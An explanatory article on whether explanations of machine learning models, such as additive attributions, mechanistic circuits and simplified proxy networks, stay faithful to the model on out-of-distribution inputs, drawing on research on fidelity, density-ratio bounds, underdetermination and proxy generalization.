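# Do explanations of a model's behavior hold outside its training distribution?

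## What does it mean for an explanation to hold outside the training distribution?

An explanation of a machine learning model describes how the model turns inputs into outputs, in a form that a person can follow more easily than the model itself. Most capable models need one. For example, a neural network that scores loan applications may contain millions of learned numbers, and a loan officer who read them all would still not know why the network rejected an applicant. An analyst therefore builds a stand-in, such as a short formula, a list of rules or a description of what the network's parts do.

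Analysts usually fit and test the stand-in on inputs like those the model learned from. These inputs come from the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the developers drew the training data. Inputs that are common under this distribution are in-distribution (ID), and those that are rare or impossible under it are out-of-distribution (OOD). An explanation holds outside the training distribution if it still predicts what the model does on OOD inputs.

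People often need an explanation to hold outside the training distribution. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) notes that many of the faults an explanation should expose only matter when the data change, as when a medical model moves from one hospital to another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. How far current methods make such predictions possible is an open question. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a contest on this question. It asks entrants to examine the internals of a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem and decide whether the model would still succeed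 after controlled changes to the problem.

### Explanations as functions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, defines an explanation g of a model f as any interpretable approximation of f. Fidelity is how closely g's predictions match f's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) measures fidelity in the same way as accuracy, but with f's outputs in place of the correct answers.

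Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, gives a precise version for models that output probabilities. Choose a distribution μ of inputs, draw an input X from it, and average the squared difference:

D(μ) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], with X drawn from μ

A smaller D means higher fidelity. For yes-or-no decisions, the analyst can instead measure the share of inputs on which g and f disagree. Both measures depend on μ, so an explanation has fidelity only relative to a particular μ. The choice of μ can matter a good deal even within the neighborhood of a single point. Burger trained a small network on a two-dimensional classification problem, picked 50 points near its decision boundary, and fitted a simple logistic formula around each. The squared disagreement averaged 0.054 over the whole neighborhood of a point. It averaged 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the point, but only 4.3%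 of the test inputs fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall score.

Explanations come in many forms, and two families matter most here. Additive explanations rest on additive models, whose output (or a fixed transformation of it) is a sum of functions of single features. For a loan model that might be

risk score = f₁(income) + f₂(loan size) + f₃(years in current job)

Generalized additive models (GAMs) are the standard family of additive models. Each term is a shape function, which an analyst can plot and read as a curve. A pure sum leaves out interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, a large loan may be harmless at a high income but ruinous at a low one. SHAP and the related method LIME apply the additive idea to one decision at a time, approximating the model's output near a single input as a baseline φ₀ plus one contribution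 φᵢ for each feature present.

A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts of a network compute what, and how they produce its output. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. Many mechanistic explanations identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components thought to carry out one behavior. Researchers can turn a circuit into a function g by ablation, which means disabling or neutralizing everything outside the circuit and running what remains. They can then compare its outputs with those of the full network. A mechanistic explanation in plain words also has to yield predictions before anyone can test it.

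A post hoc explanation is made after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. A GAM fitted directly to the loan data doesn't need one, because it is its own explanation (g = f), with perfect fidelity on every input. Rudin (2018) argues for readable models on this ground in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She writes that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. Her argument covers all possible inputs, so a post hoc explanation could still match the model perfectly on every input the training distribution can produce and be wrong only outside it.

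### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity measures how closely g matches f, while accuracy measures how closely a model's outputs match the truth, which here is whether borrowers repaid. A GAM can be perfectly readable and still be wrong about whether borrowers will repay. Rudin similarly distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works.

Fidelity and accuracy also differ in what it takes to check them. An analyst can test fidelity on an applicant who earns two million a year, real or invented, by running f and g on the applicant's numbers and comparing the outputs. To test accuracy on the same applicant, the bank needs a label, meaning the outcome of a real loan, which takes years to arrive and never arrives for people the bank rejects. Without new labels, the bank has to make an assumption, usually covariate shift. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical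 Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, define this as a change in the inputs that leaves the expected outcome for any given input the same. A recession would violate this assumption. Testing fidelity doesn't require it, because the shift doesn't change f unless somebody retrains it. But an analyst can't check every input, so someone has to think of the ones worth checking.

High fidelity is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear formula to the network's predictions and another directly to the data. He scored them with R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The formula fitted to the network's predictions matched them with a score of 0.92. It scored only 0.67 against the real costs, below both the network (0.87) and the formula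 fitted directly to the data (0.78).

In another experiment, he trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income distribution and built a linear model g to imitate it. He then tested both outside that range, on the lowest and highest tenths.

| Incomes tested | Match of g to the network (R²) | Network's error against true prices | g's error against true prices |
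|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80%, as in training | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Among the lowest-income districts, the network stayed nearly as accurate as before, but the explanation matched its outputs much less closely, with an R² of 0.289. Some of that drop could reflect less variation in predicted prices among poor districts, because R² divides the mismatch by how much the network's outputs vary. Among the highest-income districts, fidelity held steady, but the network became much less accurate than before and less accurate than its crude imitation. That comparison doesn't depend on how much the outputs vary, because the two error columns aren't divided by that variation. A bank that monitored only fidelity would have missed the network's loss of accuracy in these districts.

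### Three ways the inputs can change

Suppose the bank trained its model on past applicants. Most were over 30, none borrowed more than 50,000, and only high earners took large loans.

The mildest change is a shift in proportions. The bank opens a branch beside a university, and applicants under 25 rise from 1% to 20% of the total. The old data included every kind of applicant, but in different proportions.

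A shift in combinations is harder to spot. For example, the bank's new website might attract low earners who want to borrow 50,000. The bank has seen low incomes and loans of 50,000 before, but not together. Such a shift can change only the dependence between features, leaving each feature's own distribution the same. A statistical test applied to one feature at a time then misses the shift, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows with a worked example.

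In a shift in range, a feature takes a value beyond any observed before. For example, if the bank starts to offer loans of 80,000, no past applicant resembles the new ones, even on loan size alone.

The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. A shift in proportions stays inside the support, while a shift in range goes outside it. A shift in combinations also goes outside it if the new pairing could never have occurred in training.

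Language models face the same changes, though their inputs are not arranged in columns. The wording may differ, as when the olympiad contest keeps the logic of a geometry problem but changes the triangle's side lengths. The language may also differ. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that training text is often at least 90% English, while researchers tend to state their findings as facts about language models in general. Format matters too. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a case in which an internal feature linked to refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, failed to carry over to web text. They also imagine a training set in which all doctors are male and all men are doctors. In that set, a neuron that responds to doctors would look identical to one that responds to men, and a sentence about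 a female doctor would be a new combination of familiar words. It is often unclear which kind of shift a prompt represents. A question in Swahili may be rare or entirely new to the model, depending on training data that few outsiders can inspect.

### What a density ratio guarantees

For a shift in proportions, simple arithmetic limits how much fidelity an explanation can lose. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the number of times more common the input x has become. Let B be its largest value over all inputs. In the terms of *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), the ratio is then "B-bounded", and B = 1 means no shift at all. Let m(x) be the mismatch between g and f at x, which is never negative. Then

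average mismatch under Q = Σ Q(x) m(x)
= Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] P(x) m(x)
≤ B × Σ P(x) m(x)
= B × average mismatch under P

(For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) Simchowitz and colleagues give this as the standard bound on a predictor's error under covariate shift. It also applies to fidelity, with f in place of the ground truth.

Suppose an explanation disagrees with the loan model on 1% of training applicants. If no kind of applicant becomes more than 20 times as common, the explanation can disagree with the model on at most 20% of new applicants. It reaches 20% if, for example, it fails for exactly the applicants under 25 and their share rises from 1% to 20%. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, construct this worst case for any two yes-or-no functions by multiplying the probability of every input on which the functions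 disagree and reducing the other probabilities to compensate. Improving the bound therefore requires knowing something about where the errors lie.

In practice, the bound is often far too pessimistic. In Burger's experiment, a new distribution confined to the inner region would make those inputs about 23 times as common (1 divided by 0.043). The bound would then allow a squared disagreement of about 1.25, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The actual squared disagreement only doubled. In real bail records studied by Lakkaraju and colleagues, a rule-based explanation agreed with a neural network on 75% of defendants in one state's courts and 59% in another's. Disagreement rose from 25% to 41%, so at least one group of defendants must have become at least 1.6 times as common, which is a modest shift.

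A single unusual input can also make B very large. A version of the bound that is less sensitive to such inputs replaces the largest ratio with V², the average of the squared ratio under P. The share of disagreements under Q is then at most the square root of the product of V² and the share under P, so a V² of 4 would again take 1% to no more than 20%. Both versions require the bank to know the ratio. The bank can estimate it from old and new applications without waiting for anyone to repay, but this is hard when the ratio has no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

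The bound is uninformative outside the training support. If P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, the ratio is infinite, and so is the permitted mismatch. *Engression* (2023) notes that assuming a bounded ratio already assumes that the new inputs lie within the training support. A very small P(x) can also make the bound uninformative. If low earners with large loans made up one training applicant in 10,000 and now make up one in ten, B is at least 1,000, and an explanation with 1% disagreement gets a limit of at least 1,000%, even though disagreement cannot exceed 100%.

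An explanation can match a model on every training input and still fail badly on a new distribution. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a model that answers yes whenever a feature x₂ is at least zero, and an explanation that attributes the answer to a different feature, x₁. The two features are perfectly correlated in training, so the model and the explanation agree on every input. If the features become independent, each as likely to be positive as negative, the two agree only half the time, no better than chance. A shift in range can do worse. Suppose the model and the explanation both add one point of risk for every 1,000 borrowed, up to 50,000, the largest loan in the training data. Above that, the model's risk score stays flat while the explanation's keeps rising at the same rate. At 80,000 they differ by 30 points, even though they agreed on every training loan.

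More data from the same distribution would not have revealed either failure. A guarantee for new combinations or new ranges requires a restriction on the functions themselves, and few such restrictions are known for neural networks. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, point out that even a two-layer network has no guarantee outside the training support without further assumptions about the shift. They prove a guarantee for additive functions under new combinations, provided that the features are not too strongly correlated in training.

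## Why can an explanation fit every observed input and still be wrong elsewhere?

Many different rules can produce the same outputs on every observed input. When they do, a researcher can't tell from those observations which rule the model follows. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. In statistics, an explanation is non-identifiable if the evidence a researcher can collect doesn't distinguish it from its rivals.

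The smallest case has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in training. Suppose a model outputs 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (1,1). Four rules fit:

| Rule | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND (both are 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (at least one is 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only four rules fit the training data, because each of the two missing inputs, (0,1) and (1,0), has two possible outputs. More training data would only add copies of (0,0) and (1,1).

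When a model makes yes-or-no decisions, each unobserved input doubles the number of rules that fit the data. A loan form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows 1,048,576 sets of answers. If a bank had seen a million of them, the other 48,576 would still leave 2^48,576 possible rules, a number with more than 14,000 digits. Most of those rules are extremely complicated, and a preference for simple rules would eliminate them. But that preference doesn't help when two rules are equally simple, such as "copy the first input" and "copy the second input". Knowing how a model was trained doesn't help either, because networks can fit the same data with different rules.

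### Looking inside the model

An analyst who can see inside the model has more evidence. Suppose the model is a single neuron that adds x₁ and x₂ and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. It computes AND if the threshold is 1.5 and OR if it is 0.5, so anyone who reads the threshold knows what the model will do on (0,1) without running it.

Large networks are too complicated to read this way, so researchers record activations, the numbers that a network's parts produce on a given input, and intervene on them. Recording the sum doesn't help here, because on training inputs it is always 0 or 2, whatever the threshold. A common intervention, the interchange intervention, runs the network on one input but replaces an internal value with the value from another input. Swapping the sum between training inputs can only insert another 0 or 2. Swapping only x₁'s contribution, before the neuron adds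 it to x₂'s, can produce a sum of 1, for which AND and OR give different outputs. An intervention can test a combination that the training data never contained, but only if the researcher chooses the right value to replace.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) counted how many mechanistic explanations pass the field's usual tests, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

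Researchers have tried two strategies for explaining a network's behavior. In "where-then-what", they first find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then work out what each part computes. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that carry it out. They then use interventions to check that those parts have the effects the algorithm predicts.

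Both strategies found far too many explanations. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be validly interpreted as logical operations in about 536 ways on average, giving roughly 45,000 explanations. The algorithm-first strategy found 159 perfect mappings between candidate algorithms and parts of the network. In a network trained on images of handwritten digits, 3,209 circuits passed. Such explanations can contradict each other. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", but only the "not both" algorithm checks whether both inputs are 1.

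Missing inputs can't account for the surplus in the XOR network, because the researchers tested all four possible inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this kind of surplus to overdetermination, where a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behavior. It uses "underspecification" only for cases where many explanations fit the same data, as in the table above. In one of its examples, two internal nodes always have the same value and feed into an OR gate. A circuit that keeps only one of the nodes, whichever it is, reproduces the output. The two possible circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help to choose between them. Disabling each node in turn would show that the network works with either one alone.

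Overdetermination doesn't always threaten predictions. All 85 XOR circuits give the right output on every binary input, so an analyst who only wants to predict outputs can pick any of them. But the digit network can always be given new images, and circuits that agree on the tested images may disagree on those. Two internal nodes may have been equal throughout training, like x₁ and x₂. If a new input activates only one of them, a circuit built on one node will make a different prediction from a circuit built on the other.

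Méloux and colleagues conclude that an explanation may not need to be unique if people judge explanations by how well they support prediction and control. They argue that the field needs stricter criteria if understanding does require a unique explanation.

Later work found the same problem in language models but agrees less on how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs while holding the task fixed led the search to different circuits, but these were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis instead, and found that different defensible choices led to circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical demonstration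 would report, in three families of language models. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If that pattern holds generally, and models are less sure of their answers on unfamiliar inputs, explanations would be less likely to be unique on those inputs, which is where people most need them.

### Was the explanation ever faithful?

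*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the equal-inputs case to object to causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Under this theory, roughly, an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

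In the post's example, the network copies x₁ to an internal node and then to the output, while x₂ has no effect on it. The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. Its middle and last variables are matched to the right parts of the network, but its first is matched to x₂ instead of x₁. On (0,0) and (1,1), x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the chain has the right value at every step. This remains true if a researcher forces the middle variable to 0 or 1. The explanation therefore passes, even though it uses the wrong input. On (1,0), it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

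The post argues that this failure shows the explanation was never faithful to the mechanism, even on the training inputs. A commenter replies that an explanation should be allowed to hold only on a narrow domain if it states that domain, which here means adding the condition x₁ = x₂. Models often learn mechanisms that work on almost all their usual inputs but fail on inputs designed to break them, and the commenter wants to be able to explain the usual cases. The author agrees that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the chain a good account of the mechanism.

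The author is right about this network. "The output copies x₂" misdescribes its wiring, and would even if nobody ever ran (1,0). But failure on a new input doesn't always show that an explanation was unfaithful. Another commenter points out that, for any explanation that is valid on a finite set of inputs, someone could build a network that fits it on all of them and behaves differently on one more. The explanation might still describe every step correctly on the original inputs. Similarly, for the loan model whose risk score stops rising at 50,000, an explanation that mentions only the rising part can still correctly describe how the model treats a loan of 30,000.

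Stating the domain also solves only part of the problem. When x₁ = x₂, it is true that the output equals x₂ but still false that x₂ causes the output. The true statement is enough for a bank that wants to forecast its model's decisions on similar applicants, but a rejected applicant who asks which answer to change needs to know the cause. Changing x₂ alone would not change the decision, and the applicant couldn't learn this from the explanation, which no longer applies once x₁ and x₂ differ.

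Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards that are conflated in the debate. An explanation is behaviorally faithful, or high-fidelity, if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful over a given data distribution if its intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations at each layer. The goal is to find what they call the ur-explanation, an idealized account that uses the model's learned structures to explain its behavior on an input distribution.

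Taken literally, the layer-by-layer test doesn't catch the faulty chain, because when x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a variable matched to the wrong one still has the right value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's causal structure to match the model's at each stage, and the chain fails that requirement. Checking causal structure requires an intervention that gives x₁ and x₂ different values, so comparing activations on training inputs is not enough.

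They also hold that a model's ur-explanation is unique. This is compatible with the 45,000 explanations of the XOR network, since one of them could be the true one, but all of them scored perfectly on the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that someone who believes a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence showing which algorithm that is.

### Stating where an explanation applies

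Some methods produce explanations that specify which inputs they apply to. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* defines a local explanation as a region around an input and a simple classifier meant to approximate the model there. The Anchors method, for example, returns a box and a single answer for everything inside it. For a loan model, the box might be "income between 20,000 and 30,000, and loan between 40,000 and 50,000", with the answer "reject". This explanation doesn't apply to an applicant who earns 35,000.

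A stated domain is only useful if people can tell whether a new input belongs to it. It is easy to check an income, or whether x₁ equals x₂, but much harder to check whether a prompt is "like the training data". The analyst writing the explanation also has to know which condition matters. If all the doctors in a training set are men, an analyst who hasn't noticed won't write "valid only where doctors are male".

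A narrower domain also leaves more rival explanations standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation e as a device for answering questions about a network, such as what it would output if a certain node were set to 0. The score of e is its average error:

L(e) = E[error in e's answer to q], with q drawn from μ

This resembles the fidelity measure D(μ), except that μ is a distribution over questions, which can include interventions as well as inputs. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest L. If at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, removing questions can't reduce the number of perfect candidates and may increase it. In the two-input case, one rule fits if the domain contains all four inputs, two fit if it contains three, and four fit if it contains only (0,0) and (1,1). Narrowing the domain makes an explanation more likely to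 be true of the inputs it covers, but gives less reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report both the input distribution and the alternatives they couldn't rule out.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that causal abstraction is enough to explain one precisely specified behavior of one system, but add that people almost always want more. Their example is a child who sees two pairs of objects, one of shapes and one of faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. The proposed explanation is that the child compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An explanation restricted to shapes and faces would make no prediction about arrows, so it could not be wrong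 about them. Similarly, a variable that researchers find inside a network may exist only on the narrow set of inputs they used to find it.

Extending an explanation to new inputs requires an assumption that the observations don't supply. For causal abstraction, much depends on how freely researchers may translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. In an experiment, they matched untrained language models to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, with perfect accuracy on interchange interventions. Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding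 and Icard suggest that predictions about new inputs require translations that fit how the system itself represents information, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

### Why not run the model on the missing inputs?

With two binary inputs, an analyst can find out whether an explanation holds everywhere by running the model on the two unobserved inputs, (0,1) and (1,0). Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion possible inputs, which a fast model could still process. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰. A prompt of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions, mostly nonsense, and no computer could run the model on all of them.

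The analyst doesn't have to run the model on every input, though. To choose between two explicit explanations, it is often enough to run the model on one input where they predict different outputs. For example, the input (1,0) distinguishes "first input", which gives 1, from AND, which gives 0. This is a good reason to write explanations precisely enough to compare them. But this test can only eliminate explanations that somebody has thought of, and the model may follow a rule that nobody has proposed.

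Random testing doesn't require a list of candidates, but it easily misses rare disagreements. If an explanation is wrong on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. The result also depends on the distribution the tests are drawn from. In the two-input example, tests drawn from the training distribution will never include (0,1). Interventions on a network's internals have a similar limitation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that when backup mechanisms operate only in certain contexts, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

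Running the model also doesn't replace an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every weight in a network and can compute its output on any input, yet still don't understand it. They connect understanding with compression, which means finding a description that is shorter than the observations and can reproduce them or predict new ones. A table of every output the model has produced would have perfect fidelity on those inputs, but a bank couldn't use it to predict the model's output for an applicant whose answers aren't in it.

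## Does a simplified copy of a network behave like the network on new inputs?

To get a short description of a network, a researcher can reduce the many activations inside a layer to a few numbers, plot them and look for an algorithm in the plot. This works only if the discarded information matters little. To check, the researcher can run the network with the simplified activations in place of the originals. This modified network is called a proxy, a simplified copy that produces its own output on any input, including inputs the researcher never plotted.

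Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, built simplified copies of small language models and tested them on new kinds of input. Most of the copies matched the original models less closely on these inputs than on familiar ones. Some performed worse than the original, and one performed better.

### Three ways to simplify attention

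The models were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer represents each token of its input (a word, a character or, here, a bracket) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Components called attention heads move information between positions. For each position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j that it can draw on, a key vector kⱼ. The dot product of the two is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

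weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

The head then passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions. Explaining a head largely means working out which features of the text its keys and queries encode. Friedman and colleagues simplified heads in three ways.

- **Projection.** They ran 1,000 training sequences through the model and collected the keys and queries. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then gave them a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation among the vectors each one captures. They kept the first few directions, dropped the rest of each vector and computed attention from what remained. Principal component analysis (PCA) is nearly the same method.
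- **Clustering.** They sorted the same keys and queries into groups of similar vectors and replaced each vector with the center of the nearest group. Attention then becomes a list of cases, such as "queries in group 3 match keys in group 7".
- **One-hot attention.** They left the keys and queries alone but gave the highest-scoring position a weight of 1 and every other position 0.

Projection and clustering depend on data, because a different sample of text would give different directions and groups. One-hot attention changes the model's formula and requires no sample of text.

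### Matching brackets

The first task was to complete strings from a Dyck language, which is a set of strings of balanced brackets such as ([]{}). To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners, so looking at nearby brackets wasn't enough.

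The researchers trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of 32 numbers on 200,000 sentences. People had already written a two-layer transformer algorithm for this task by hand, in which the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position and the second looks for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Plots of the trained models' leading directions resembled this algorithm. The researchers then simplified the second layer's head and compared each simplified copy with its original.

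The test sentences differed from the training sentences in structure and in nesting depth, which went up to 20. Structure here means the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so ([]) and {()} have the same structure.

| Test sentences | Original model's accuracy | Proxy with a few SVD directions | One-hot proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training | perfect | nearly 100% same predictions with 4 directions | faithful |
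| New structures | nearly perfect | deviates considerably | faithful |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | less accurate than the original with 8 directions | slightly more accurate than the original |

A proxy that kept only four of 32 directions reproduced almost every prediction on familiar structures, but it often failed on new structures where the original still succeeded. Proxies made by clustering showed the same pattern. Forecasts based on these proxies would have underestimated how well the model handles new structures. For example, the eight-direction proxy failed at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original usually found the right bracket.

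One-hot attention had the opposite fault. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so it would have led an analyst to overestimate the model. The advantage came mainly from cases where the original gave the correct bracket the highest weight but spread too much weight over the others. Suppose the correct bracket scores 5 points higher than 50 others, which are all tied. Softmax gives it 75% of the weight. If it leads by only 3 points, it gets 29%, although it still ranks first. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. The lead may shrink with depth because the models' representations of deeper levels are closer together, as the plots show. Longer inputs can also dilute attention. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, softmax weights must spread toward equality as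 the number of positions grows.

The long sentences with new structures were not really out-of-distribution. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh sentences from the training distribution, and the results were nearly identical. Almost all of these sentences had new structures too, because there are so many possible structures. Their in-distribution test used only sentences with familiar structures, which are unusually short, at 30 brackets or fewer. So the four-direction proxy passed on an easy part of the training distribution and failed on more typical samples from it. Length can't be the whole reason, because the proxies also did worse on short sentences with new structures. Deeper nesting is the clearer out-of-distribution test, since no training sentence was nested more than 10 deep.

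### Completing code

For a more realistic task, Friedman and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to predict the next character in Java functions. They tested the models on other Java functions, on Java with deeper nesting, and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They projected the keys and queries of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They used only characters that the original model had predicted correctly, so every mismatch was a new error.

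The simplified copies matched the originals more often on Java than on the other languages, and the difference was statistically significant at every number of directions tested. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function.

One head stood out because its match on repeated names fell to 75% in Java, and to as low as 61% in an unseen language, when the researchers reduced its keys and queries from 64 directions to 16. It appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. If a function has already used the name "userCount", such a head can help complete it after "userC". The original head's copying still worked in the unseen languages, but it relied more on the directions that the reduction had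 removed.

The proxies showed no discernible gap on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code often reveals which bracket comes next. Friedman and colleagues also used SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "turn thrice" that a model translates into commands. One test required the model to handle "jump" in longer instructions after seeing the verb only on its own in training. The model was about 99% accurate, and its proxies showed no gap. Earlier research had found that models passing this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs would also work for "jump". A second SCAN test, with longer sequences than in training, produced a small but consistent gap.

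### Why low-variance directions can matter on new inputs

SVD ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which need not reflect how much the model depends on them. Each attention score is a sum of two parts:

q·k = (part from the kept directions) + (part from the dropped directions)

If the correct key leads by 10 points on the kept part and the dropped part never changes the difference by more than 2, removing the dropped part never changes which key has the higher score. But if two keys in a new input tie on the kept part, the dropped part determines which one scores higher.

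Something like this seems to have happened with the brackets. One of the leading directions encoded whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is enough to determine the exact depth in sentences that never nest more than two deep. But after "([{", the next closing bracket has to match the "{" at depth 3, not the "(" at depth 1, and both depths are odd. Telling them apart takes a finer measure of depth, which the proxies had partly lost. When a proxy chose a different bracket from the original on short sentences with new structures, the two choices were usually an even number of positions apart, as this account predicts.

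Friedman and colleagues suggest two ways a projection might lose something important. The sample used to choose the directions may not contain the relevant feature. For example, the model may use extra directions for depths beyond 10, which can't be identified from training sentences. Or the feature may be present but weakly represented. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on held-out data, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. An earlier study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found that a feature's frequency in the training data also affects how strongly a network represents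 it.

Evidence from larger models supports the claim that variance is a poor guide to importance, but not that low-variance directions matter little on familiar inputs. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the activations passing between the middle blocks of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and measured perplexity, a score for next-word prediction where lower is better. The full model scored 47 on held-out text from the same corpus. Perplexity rose to 3,441 with 8 of 768 directions, which captured about 95% of the variance, and was still 145 with 256 directions, which captured about 99.9%. This intervention was much harsher than simplifying one head's keys and queries because it restricted everything that passed between the blocks, so a projection that does little harm in one part of a model can do severe damage in another, even on familiar inputs.

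A simplified copy that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't always behave more like the original network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested two simplified versions of the layers that process each position separately in the language model Gemma 3 4B. The first kept only the most active neurons and applied a trained linear correction. The second was a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a layer using a small number of active features. The first version reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately, but it kept the model's final predictions closer to the original's.

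### Would fitting on broader data help?

If the directions miss features that were absent from the sample, a broader sample may help. Friedman and colleagues expect this to narrow some gaps, for example by including deeply nested sentences when forming the clusters. But a few such sentences may not be enough. Suppose the model uses a direction only for deep nesting, and deeply nested sentences make up 1% of the sample. The direction then has only about 1% of the variance it would have if every sentence were deeply nested, and SVD may still rank it too low to keep.

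Engineers who compress language models to save memory face a similar problem, because they often fit low-dimensional versions of keys on one body of text and use them on another. *OjaKV* (2025) reports that directions fitted to Wikipedia articles had a relative reconstruction error of 0.035 on those articles and 0.255 on a news summarization task. Updating the directions as the model processed the new text reduced the error.

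*SAKI-RoPE* (2026) tested all nine pairings of fitting text and test text from literature, non-fiction and computer code. It measured recall, the share of the most relevant keys that a compressed index finds. Switching between literature and non-fiction lowered recall by 0.05 to 0.07, and switching between prose and code lowered it by 0.08 to 0.17. Directions chosen for their effect on attention scores gave higher recall than PCA in all nine pairings, by 0.048 to 0.071. But recall fell by about the same amount for both methods when the text changed, so choosing directions this way did not make recall more robust.

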